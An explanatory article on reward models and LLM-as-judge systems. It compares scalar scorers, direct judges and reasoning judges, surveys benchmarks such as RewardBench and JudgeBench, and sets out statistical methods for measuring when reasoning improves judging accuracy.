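# When reasoning before judging makes a reward model more accurate, and when it does not

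## What a reward model decides, and three ways to reach the verdict

A reward model scores or ranks the responses of another model, usually a language model. Developers use one when they need thousands or millions of judgments about which response is better and cannot pay people to make them all.

The best-known use of a reward model is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N selection does not change the weights. A system samples N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a further use in preparing data, where developers rank sampled responses and train only on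 the best. Reward models also stand in for human graders in comparisons between two finished systems. A wrong verdict in best-of-N selection spoils one answer, while a consistent error in training leads the language model to learn that error.

All of these depend on deciding which of two responses to a prompt is better. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them labelled better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair about Schrödinger's cat. Response A explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with a cat in a sealed box that is metaphorically both alive and dead until someone looks. Response B is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", so a judge has only that word to tell them apart. A is right, since entanglement concerns linked particles.

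### The scalar scorer

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a scalar scorer, developers replace that layer, or add to it, so that the model outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues describe in *RewardBench* (2024). The number is the reward, r. It goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

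P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many preference pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

The loss shrinks as the better response's reward rises relative to the other's. Liu and colleagues ran a public scorer on the cat responses, and it gave 4.48 to A and 4.47 to B. If these scores are treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, the gap of 0.01 gives A a 0.5025 probability of winning. The verdict is correct, but the loss is 0.688, close to the 0.693 for a tie. A gap of 2 would have given a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. The same scorer gave 4.66 to a third response, which repeats the entanglement error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The correct answer loses to this third response, with about a 0.46 probability of winning.

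Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 100 to every reward changes no verdict, so a score of 4.48 has no meaning by itself and isn't comparable with a score from another model. The scorer processes each response separately, in one pass, without generating any text first.

### The direct judge

A direct judge keeps the language model's original output layer. The prompt contains the question, both responses and a request to answer "A" or "B", and the verdict comes from the probability that the model puts on each letter:

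P(A beats B) = p("A" | prompt, A, B)

If "A" gets a probability of 0.7 and "B" gets 0.3, the judge picks A, and the 0.7 measures its confidence. An off-the-shelf chat model can do this with no extra training. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) also trained a model to do this, using the ordinary next-token loss, −log p(correct letter | prompt, A, B).

The format might matter a good deal for the cat pair. Both responses are in the same input, so the network can compare "superposition" directly with "entanglement", which a scorer that reads one response at a time cannot do. The direct judge also doesn't assume that each response has a fixed score, as Bradley-Terry does. Fixed scores always produce a consistent ranking, but a judge that compares pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

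### The reasoning judge

A reasoning judge is the same kind of model with one more step. It first samples a rationale, the written reasoning that precedes the verdict, and then gives the verdict with the rationale added to its input:

rationale ~ p( · | prompt, A, B)

verdict ~ p( · | prompt, A, B, rationale)

A good rationale for the cat pair would establish that a cat both alive and dead is an example of superposition, that entanglement needs linked particles, and that B therefore names the wrong effect. The verdict is then easy to reach, but if the rationale gets the physics wrong, the verdict tends to reflect the error.

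Mahan and colleagues print two real rationales for a simpler prompt, a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is a sentence listing sharks, whales and dolphins. A prompted Llama 3.1 8B model compared the responses on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and chose B as more detailed. A version of the same model that the researchers had trained to judge chose A, reasoning that the user had asked for two species and B gave three. Both models reasoned at some length, but they based their verdicts on different criteria.

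Sampling makes the verdict partly a matter of luck, since a second run may produce a different rationale and a different winner. The usual remedy is to draw several and take a majority vote; Mahan and colleagues used 32 samples. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used 32 as well, but averaged probabilities where Mahan and colleagues counted votes. Their judge looks at a single solution and answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", so with K rationales the score is

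score = (1/K) × [p("Yes" | rationale 1) + … + p("Yes" | rationale K)]

A direct judge generates one token, and a reasoning judge generates perhaps several hundred. Voting is optional and multiplies the reasoning judge's compute, since a vote of 32 requires 32 rationales.

### One response at a time, or two together

Reward models can also be pairwise, comparing two responses, or pointwise, scoring each response alone. A scalar scorer is pointwise when it runs, even though it is usually trained on pairs. Direct and reasoning judges can work either way.

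Zhang and colleagues give a pointwise example from school arithmetic. Tim cancels a $60 cable package, pays $10 for one streaming service, and gets two others, normally $10 each, as a bundle at 20% off. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", charges him $8 for the bundle, and concludes that he saves $42, when the correct answer is $34. A scalar scorer trained on right and wrong solutions gave this one 0.999 out of 1. The reasoning judge calculated the price of the bundle, found the error, and gave the solution 0.0015. The example was chosen to show the method at its best, but it illustrates how a rationale can show where a solution goes wrong, which a score alone cannot do.

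Pointwise ratings from language models are coarse. When Malik and colleagues asked models to rate responses from 1 to 10, several candidates often received the same rating, which left no way to choose between them. Pairwise verdicts can depend on which response comes first. They also scale badly, because ranking 16 responses takes only 16 pointwise scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons.

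### "Generative" does not mean "reasoning"

Much of the literature divides reward models into discriminative ones (the scalar scorers) and generative ones, and treats the generative ones as the models that reason. For instance, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a generative reward model as one that produces explicit critiques. That definition leaves out the direct judge, which generates its verdict as a token of text but produces no critique.

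A judge can have either property without the other. Mahan and colleagues trained generative judges both with and without a rationale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, used Qwen3 models that have a reasoning mode and switched it on or off, so the judge was generative in both cases. Mahan and colleagues also mention a hybrid, by Ankner and others, that writes out its reasoning and then produces a Bradley-Terry score.

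If a reasoning judge beats a scalar scorer by ten points, the gain may come from the rationale, from keeping the language model's output layer, or from reading both responses side by side. The direct judge is the control that separates these causes, and a comparison without one can't show that reasoning produced the gain.

### What the test sets ask

Most evidence on this subject measures judge accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the response labelled better. What the figure means depends on who or what supplied the label. Four test sets come up repeatedly. Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench largely from existing material, and Malik and colleagues built its harder successor, RewardBench 2, mostly from unpublished prompts that real users had typed. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test set of the same name, and RM-Bench comes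 from the paper with the cat example.

| Test set and section | Items | What makes the better response better | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 358 | Overall quality, often a strong model against a weak one | Known gap between models, or earlier ratings; checked by people |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 456 | It follows the actual instruction; many rivals only look good | Mostly deliberate construction; checked by people |
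| RewardBench: Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming | Type of prompt |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics or code | Reference solutions; code with known bugs |
| RewardBench 2: Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| RewardBench 2: Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It meets a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Checking programs |
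| RewardBench 2: Math | 183 | Correct answer | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
| RewardBench 2: Safety | 450 | Proper refusal or compliance | Written rubrics, then a manual check |
| RewardBench 2: Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Construction: the others answer an altered prompt |
| JudgeBench: Knowledge, Reasoning, Math, Coding | 154, 98, 56, 42 | Correct answer | Answer keys and automatic checkers |
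| RM-Bench: Chat | 129 | No planted factual error | Human annotators |
| RM-Bench: Math, Code | 529, 228 | Correct answer or working code | Answer keys; unit tests |
| RM-Bench: Safety | 441 | As in RewardBench | Type of prompt |

RewardBench 2 has a sixth section, Ties, with 102 prompts that have many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Ties needs its own scoring rule, and some studies, including *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), leave it out.

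Two of these sets are designed to remove shortcuts. In JudgeBench, GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair, so a reward model can't use authorship or house style to identify the right one. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. RM-Bench has three versions of every response: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting. It compares each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one, for nine comparisons per prompt. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting.

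Section names are a poor guide to what a benchmark tests. The Chat sections of RM-Bench and RewardBench both test little about taste. RM-Bench's tests whether a judge can spot a false statement, and RewardBench's tests whether it can tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

### Correctness labels and taste labels

A correctness label records something that an answer key, a program or an expert could confirm, while a taste label records which response somebody liked better. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older test sets of human preferences tops out between 60% and 70% because the annotators disagree with one another. A judge that scores 68% on those sets may be about as good as the labels allow, but one that scores 68% on mathematics has picked the incorrect response in about a third of the pairs.

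Tan and colleagues propose that when the two kinds of merit conflict, a judge should consider first whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If a prompt asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question. Under this rule the ocean-animals pair is hardly a matter of taste, since one response gave two species as asked and the other did not. The order is sensible for questions that have correct answers, but it offers little help in judging a poem.

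Some labels fit neither description. Safety labels record a policy about what a model ought to do, which people can dispute. Malik and colleagues dropped several contested categories for that reason, but in one of their sample items, the reply labeled correct is a refusal to help someone build a homemade tattoo gun. For their Factuality labels, GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the result, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. This filter doesn't remove errors that both models share.

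Together, these four sets mostly test correctness and instruction following, so a high average across them is very little evidence that a judge can predict what people enjoy. Testing that requires preference votes from many people, such as those in the test set from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

### What guessing would score

A random guess is right half the time on a pair of responses, but only 25% of the time on RewardBench 2, which sets one good response against three bad ones. The good response also has to beat all three rivals, so a scorer that won each comparison 80% of the time, independently, would pick the right response only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). *Beyond Rubrics* has judges choose among all four responses, while Zhang and colleagues, in their study of the reasoning switch, describe the same benchmark as pairs, so percentages from the two papers are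 not comparable.

On JudgeBench, the score expected from random guessing depends on the type of judge. Tan and colleagues run each pairwise judge twice, with the responses in swapped order, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A pairwise judge that guessed at random would score 25%, because it would have to be right both times, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. Order makes no difference to a scalar scorer, so random guessing would still score 50%.

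## How to measure what reasoning adds to a judge

The cleanest way to measure what reasoning adds is to run the same model twice on a set of labelled preference pairs, first with reasoning off and then with it on, and study the pairs on which its verdict changed.

### The procedure

The first step is to compare the same model with and without reasoning, keeping the prompt and the rest of the system the same. Models with a reasoning switch, such as Qwen3, make this easy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges that look for omissions in clinical notes, at first ran its single-stage judges without reasoning and a new two-stage pipeline with a medium amount of it, so the pipeline's gain could have come from either change. The study then reran the pipeline with reasoning off. On the same 38 pairs, the pipeline scored 0.828 without reasoning and 0.813 with it (chance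 is 0.5), so reasoning was not the source of the gain.

Next, the judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. Reasoning may strengthen or weaken a judge's bias towards one position, and if the better response came first in most of the pairs, that change would look like a change in accuracy. The tester can average the accuracy of the two runs, or count a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right, as Tan and colleagues do on JudgeBench. The second method also depends on how consistent the judge is, so the two methods can give different gains for the same judge.

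The tester then sorts the pairs into four groups. Both modes may be right, or both wrong. A pair is corrected if only the reasoning judge gets it right, and spoiled if only the direct judge does. The gain in accuracy depends on these last two counts alone:

gain = (corrected − spoiled) / all pairs

Suppose that reasoning corrects a judge's verdicts on 130 of 1,000 pairs and makes 50 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 8 points, but you can't tell from accuracy alone that reasoning introduced those 50 errors. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again with about four times as much reasoning. Its agreement score was 0.840 both times because the ten verdicts that changed cancelled each other out.

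The last step is to break the counts down by task. Suppose that the 1,000 pairs consist of 400 on maths and 600 from ordinary chat:

| Pairs | Number | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 400 | 110 | 10 | +25.0 | +20.2 to +29.8 |
| Chat | 600 | 20 | 40 | −3.3 | −5.8 to −0.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 130 | 50 | +8.0 | +5.4 to +10.6 |

The 8-point average describes neither group well, and it depends on the mix of pairs. If 90% of the pairs came from chat, the same judge would lose about half a point by reasoning on every pair (0.1 × 25 − 0.9 × 3.3).

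### Ruling out luck

McNemar's test is the standard check on paired counts like these. It ignores the pairs on which the two modes agree, since those can't favour either mode. If reasoning made no difference on balance, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a correction as a spoiling, like a coin toss. With b corrected and c spoiled pairs, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and luck alone pushes it above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For all 1,000 pairs it is 80² / 180 = 35.6. For maths it is 100² / 120 = 83.3, and for chat 20² / 60 = 6.7. All three clear the bar, including the loss on chat. A quick version of the same rule is that the gap between the two counts should exceed about twice the square root of their sum.

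The intervals in the table come from the same counts. With n pairs, the standard error of the gain is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, which is 1.3 points for the full set. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If a tester treated chat accuracies of 85% and 81.7% as results from two separate samples of 600, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.12, and the tester might dismiss it. The paired counts give a p-value of about 0.01. Readers therefore can't judge a small gain when a paper reports only the two accuracies.

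When few verdicts change, it is better to calculate exactly how likely the split would be if each change were a coin toss. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gives a good example, though its models answered law-school admission questions rather than judging answers. On a 77-question test, turning thinking on made four of GPT-5's wrong answers right and none of its right answers wrong. That is a gain of 5.2 points, but four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so p = 0.125. On a set of 1,037 questions, the counts were 38 and 3, a smaller but far more certain gain of 3.4 points.

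A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that reasoning has no effect. To keep the two cases apart, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, sort their comparisons into three groups. Two judges are "separated" if the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero and at "parity" if the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. Anything else is inconclusive. They compute the intervals by resampling whole submissions, because verdicts on the same submission are not independent. When a judge sees each pair in two orders, both verdicts likewise need to be resampled together, because judging a thousand pairs twice does not increase the sample to two thousand pairs.

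### Qwen3 on RewardBench

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, followed this procedure closely. They took three small models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and ran each on RewardBench with thinking off and on. The prompt was the same in both modes, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. The sampling settings differed slightly, because the researchers followed the recommended values for each mode. Accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

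| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.97 → 83.03 | 44.52 → 46.60 | 47.77 → 48.11 | 51.53 → 70.32 |
| 1.7B | 86.45 → 93.02 | 46.60 → 60.14 | 71.59 → 71.69 | 65.79 → 86.92 |
| 4B | 95.11 → 96.09 | 60.09 → 78.78 | 84.19 → 87.70 | 77.06 → 96.08 |

The Reasoning section, which covers maths and code, gains 19 to 21 points at every model size. Safety gains almost nothing in the two smaller models and 3.5 points in the largest, where a written rubric raised the score more than thinking did. As the models grow, the gain on Chat shrinks from 19 points to 1, since the 4B direct judge is already right 95% of the time. But the gain on Chat Hard grows from 2 points to nearly 19. The smallest model scores below chance on Chat Hard in both modes, and presumably can't follow these comparisons well enough for reasoning to help. So the gain depends on the model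 as well as the task, and is probably largest on tasks that the model can work out but can't answer immediately.

In Jayarao and colleagues' accuracy figures, the gap between the modes is largest in the Reasoning category at 1.7B and 4B. At 0.6B it is largest in Chat, at 19.06 points, compared with 18.79 in Reasoning. They write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap, but their figures don't support this at any size.

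They also publish the corrected and spoiled shares for the 4B model, which few studies do:

| Section | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain from these shares | Gain from the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.66% | 1.82% | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Chat Hard | 22.53% | 3.96% | 18.57 | 18.69 |
| Safety | 6.15% | 2.70% | 3.45 | 3.51 |
| Reasoning | 16.58% | 1.72% | 14.86 | 19.02 |

The last two columns should match, but they differ for Reasoning. The shares imply that the direct judge scored 81.57% on that section, while the accuracy table lists 77.06%. Calculated from the shares, Chat Hard has the largest gain at 4B, which may be the source of the claim in the text. The gain on Reasoning is large with either figure, so the main finding holds, but the order of the top two sections is uncertain.

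The shares also allow a rough significance test. Chat has 358 pairs, each judged in both orders, for a total of 716 verdicts. Reasoning corrected about 19 of these and spoiled about 13. A fair coin flipped 32 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so the Chat gain may well be luck. For Safety the counts are about 91 and 40. Chance would rarely produce a split that uneven, even if both counts are halved because each pair appears twice. But reasoning spoiled nearly one Safety verdict for every two it corrected, compared with about one for every ten in the Reasoning category.

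### The same models on three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with reasoning switched on and off. They used the same sampling temperature for both modes and recorded how many tokens each mode used. With reasoning on, overall accuracy rose from 70.04% to 78.35% for the 1.7B model, from 81.96% to 86.50% for the 4B and from 82.20% to 87.86% for the 8B.

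Their results by domain appear only as points on a chart, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. On all three benchmarks, reasoning improves accuracy most in maths and coding, both in total and relative to the extra tokens it uses. Safety and knowledge questions gain little, and in some cases reasoning lowers accuracy. The two modes also agree more as the models grow, because a larger direct judge gets more pairs right without reasoning. That leaves less to gain from choosing the better mode for each pair, which the researchers later train a router to do.

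Some of these results rest on few pairs. The version of JudgeBench in this study has 620 pairs, more than the 350 described earlier, but only 73 are about coding and 90 about maths. If reasoning corrected the judge on 12 coding pairs and made it wrong on 5, the gain would be almost 10 points, with an exact p-value of about 0.14. RewardBench gives much more reliable estimates, with 984 coding pairs and 447 on maths. Its "Chat" domain in this study merges Chat with Chat Hard, which hides the contrast that Jayarao and colleagues found between the two. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention running the judge a second time with the responses swapped. Their prompt tells the judge to avoid position bias, but that is a weak substitute.

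The two studies agree that maths and code gain most from reasoning and that safety gains little. They are not fully independent, though, since both use Qwen3 models, including two of the same sizes, and both include RewardBench. A quirk of that model family or benchmark would show up in both.

### Where comparisons mislead

The "off" setting may still include some reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' non-reasoning mode, the prompt asks the judge to compare the responses and briefly explain its choice before giving a verdict, so their results show what long reasoning adds to short reasoning. The same may be true of the study by Jayarao and colleagues. They estimate that the 4B model with thinking off used about 18% as much computation to write its output for Chat pairs as to read the input, which is far too much for a single letter. To measure the effect of having any rationale at all, a study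 would need a third condition in which the model outputs only "A" or "B".

The amount of reasoning a model does with thinking mode on also varies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models from different developers and found that thinking mode used an average of 33 tokens per call in Claude and 2,639 in Qwen3.5. If reasoning helps one model's judgments and not another's, the second model may have done very little reasoning. Reporting token counts beside the accuracies would show whether it did.

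A leaderboard is worse evidence than either, because its entries differ in size, age and training data. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of reward models on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking on scored 86.85%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off scored 75.51%. Most of that 11-point gap comes from differences between the models other than thinking, since Opus 4.7 scored 86.18% with thinking off. A side experiment by Zhang and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Accuracy rose from 67.32% to 79.93%, but the direct judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the reasoning judge was a different Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning. Some of the 12.6-point gain may come from that extra training and would remain if the second model judged without reasoning first.

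Majority votes can also bias a comparison, since a scalar scorer gives the same number every time and gains nothing from repetition. A study that reports a vote for one judge and a single run for another compares different amounts of computation. Jayarao and colleagues also tried voting with the direct judge. Tripling its computation added between 0.3 and 1.6 points in the 4B model, so voting alone can't explain the gains from thinking in their study. A fair comparison reports single runs for every judge and gives the vote results separately.

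Some outputs contain no usable verdict. With thinking on, the 0.6B model failed to give its answer in the required format on 13.88% of Reasoning pairs, against 7.49% with thinking off. The 4B model almost never failed. Dropping such cases instead of marking them wrong can shift the result by several points. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports accuracy both ways for Gemma 4 31B on 32 questions from RewardBench 2. Thinking raised accuracy from 75.39% to 80.08% over all verdicts, but only from 87.33% to 87.61% among the decisive ones, so in that tiny sample it mostly made the judge's verdicts decisive more often.

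### Larger models

Both Qwen3 studies use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but developers often judge with much larger ones. Huang and colleagues came closest to running the same test on 2026 models, switching thinking on and off in five judges and averaging over both answer orders. Thinking added 0.67 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.61 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.87 for Qwen3 14B and 1.73 for Qwen3 4B, but Qwen3 8B lost 0.91.

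Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually improves performance, and it did for four of the five judges. However, they give no paired counts, and Opus 4.7's gain of 0.67 points is a net change of only about nine pairs. Suppose its two modes disagreed on 5% of the pairs, or about 67. A split of 38 to 29 would produce the reported gain, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The results by type of legal task are even noisier. Qwen3 14B gains 4.4 points on analysis and loses 3.6 on legal writing, but that loss is a net change of only four or five of the 124 writing pairs.

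Other recent studies vary the amount of reasoning without turning it off. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark answers to 600 very hard exam questions at low and at medium effort. On average, accuracy differed by 0.1 points between the two levels, and 2% of the verdicts changed. The study's design weakens this as evidence against reasoning. The judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare it with the one they were marking, and their accuracy averaged 96.5%. The labels also came partly from the judges themselves. Where at least 90% of the 60 judge configurations agreed, the majority verdict became the label, which leaves little room for one setting to score higher than another.

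Rao and Callison-Burch found that high reasoning effort did not change their main conclusions about three fast, low-priced judges that scored work against rubrics. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, extra reasoning did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it raised the agreement of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest setting. A judge that already reasons for 2,400 tokens per proof, as Gemini did by default, may gain little from 8,000 more.

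The evidence suggests that stronger judges gain less from reasoning on many tasks. Small models gained most on maths and code, where accuracy rose 19 points, but we don't know how much of that gain would remain in a frontier model, because none of these studies tested one as a judge of those tasks with reasoning fully off.

### Consistency checks without labels

All of this requires labelled pairs, which a team with a new kind of task may not have. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial substitute called Sage, which checks whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, making 19,500 judgments in total, and may declare a tie. In the easy version, six models of varying strength wrote the answers,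 and in the hard version, one model wrote all six.

Sage reports intra-pair instability (IPI), the share of pairs on which swapping the order of the answers changes the judge's preference. If 3 of the 15 pairs flip, IPI is 0.2. Sage also reports weak total order violation (TOV), the smallest number of the 30 judgments that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer comes first, has an IPI of zero on those three pairs but a TOV of 2, because one of the preferences has to be reversed in both orders.

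Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of thirteen judges, with an IPI of 0.072 on the easy version and 0.250 on the hard one, which means it still contradicted itself on a quarter of the close pairs. Its IPI on the hard version ranged from 0.193 on maths to 0.291 on precise instruction following. Its TOV on the hard version was 4.08. Each flipped pair requires at least one change, so flips alone account for at least 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 of that. Circular preferences seem to add little, so the two measures largely capture the same weakness.

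If a question has a true ranking, TOV also gives a minimum number of errors, because verdicts that contradict each other can't all be right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least 4.08 of every 30 hard judgments must be wrong on average, or about 14%. TOV doesn't give a maximum. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score a perfect zero on both measures but fail the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, which test for that shortcut.

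Feng and colleagues find that consistency tracks accuracy across models. On 599 labeled questions from RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between a judge's error rate and its IPI was 0.89. But the thirteen judges range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and over such a wide range almost any two measures of ability would correlate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a change which makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate. In their test of reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B grew more consistent as its effort setting rose from low to high, but that doesn't show whether its verdicts were right more often. A team without labels can run the consistency check in both modes and then label a few hundred of the pairs on which the modes disagree, since only those pairs affect the gain.

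## Why reasoning changes a verdict for better or worse

A direct judge has to reach its verdict in a single pass through the network, while a reasoning judge can write down an intermediate result and use it later. In the example about Tim's streaming services, the model can write that two $10 services cost $16 after the discount, and use that figure in the next step. This helps a lot when the verdict depends on a calculation. When the verdict depends on a fact the model never learned, or on what a group of readers happened to like, the extra steps may add nothing or lead the judge to a confident mistake.

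### An illustrative model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that one fact decides each pair, such as a slip in the arithmetic. The judge finds this fact with probability s and picks the right response. With probability e it settles on something false and picks the wrong one. Otherwise it relies on surface cues, such as length, fluency and formatting, which point to the right response with probability g. Then

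accuracy = s + (1 − s − e)g

| Judge | s | e | g | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.20 | 0 | 0.6 | 68% |
| Reasoning, on a question it can work out from the text | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 84% |
| Reasoning, on a question whose answer it cannot recall | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 59% |

If g stays the same, the gain from reasoning is

gain = (rise in s) × (1 − g) − (rise in e) × g

When g is 0.6, a rise in e lowers accuracy one and a half times as much as an equal rise in s raises it. This ratio grows as the cues become more reliable. If the cues were right 95% of the time, the direct judge in the table would score 96%, and the same reasoning that added 16 points when g was 0.6 would lower the score to 89%, though e would probably also be lower on pairs that easy. If the cues were misleading and g was 0.3, the direct judge would score 44% and the reasoning judge almost 80%. This may be why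 the 4B model tested by Jayarao and colleagues gained far more on Chat Hard, where many of the wrong responses look good, than on ordinary Chat.

The model can't predict a benchmark score, because accuracy alone doesn't determine the individual values of s, e and g. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a judge relying on surface cues has missed the deciding fact. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied 64 open-weight judges using a probe, a small classifier that reads a judge's internal activations. On pairs designed to mislead, the probe agreed with people clearly more often than the judge's verdict did, so a judge may have the information it needs and still give the wrong verdict. The probe's advantage was concentrated in tests where surface features strongly predicted the human labels.

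How reasoning affects s, e and g depends on what makes the right verdict right. A developer can ask four questions about this before running any test:

| Question | Example | What reasoning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge derive the verdict from the text? | Does the solution add up? | Raise s a great deal |
| Must the judge recall something? | Which oxide makes Mars red? | Raise s if the model has stored the fact, and e if it has not |
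| Does a policy fix the verdict? | Should the response have been a refusal? | Raise s if the judge knows the policy |
| Is it a matter of taste? | Which poem do readers prefer? | Change g, for better or worse |

The answers depend more on the label than on the subject. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) calls a domain creative if quality is decided by experts or voters rather than by criteria set in advance. It counts even maths and coding as creative, since people decide which code to merge and which work wins a prize. Whether a program passes its tests can be derived, but a maintainer's decision to accept it depends partly on taste.

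### When the judge can derive the verdict

A similar division appears in research on solving problems rather than judging solutions. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Each compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting (CoT), which asks a model to reason before answering. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average performance was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. The researchers also tested 14 models themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

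One study tested why reasoning helps by separating planning from execution. A model first turned a maths problem into a short Python program. It then either gave the answer straight from the program or worked through the program step by step. On many datasets, having the plan accounted for little of the gain, and the model had to work through the steps to do well. Running the program in a Python interpreter worked better still in most settings. Reasoning mainly helps a model carry out steps and keep track of the results, but software that can carry out the same steps exactly usually does this better.

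A judge checking a solution does the same kind of work, so the finding should also apply to judging. The papers that Sprague and colleagues collected contain little direct evidence of this, and it is mixed. Reasoning helped a great deal on one private dataset for evaluating dialogue, but not on essay scoring.

Zhang and colleagues, who found the largest gains in maths and code, also read individual verdicts and describe three patterns. In the first, reasoning helps because the judge has to check something. In their maths example, the reasoning judge redid a calculation and chose the correct answer, while the direct judge preferred the more detailed explanation. In the second, reasoning is redundant because the right choice is already plain. In the example for this pattern, one response says that iron oxide makes Mars look red, and the other says copper oxide. Both judges picked iron oxide.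 The direct judge identified the error in a short explanation, so the longer rationale used more compute without changing the choice.

Zhang and colleagues attribute such cases to surface cues, but "copper" looks no worse than "iron". More likely, the model recalls this fact at once, so s is already close to 1 without long reasoning.

In the third pattern, reasoning hurts because the judge considers too much and brings in irrelevant criteria. In the illustrative model, this would be a fall in g, as weak cues displace better ones. However, the example Zhang and colleagues print, a medical question, could also be a case of a higher e, since the judge's rationale reaches a different answer from the one labelled correct. The three patterns are a reasonable account of what can happen, but Zhang and colleagues don't count how often each occurs, and a handful of selected examples can't show which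 is most common.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) divided a human-labeled test set into five categories of everyday tasks and estimated the share of pairs in each that needed reasoning to judge. They then measured how much supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example judgments, improved a 7B judge in each category. F1, a measure of agreement with the labels, rose by 15.2 points for office software, where 7% of pairs needed reasoning, but by only 3.6 points for everyday utilities, where 24% did. Across the five categories, the gain was about 0.41 points smaller for each additional percentage point of pairs that needed reasoning (R² = 0.53).

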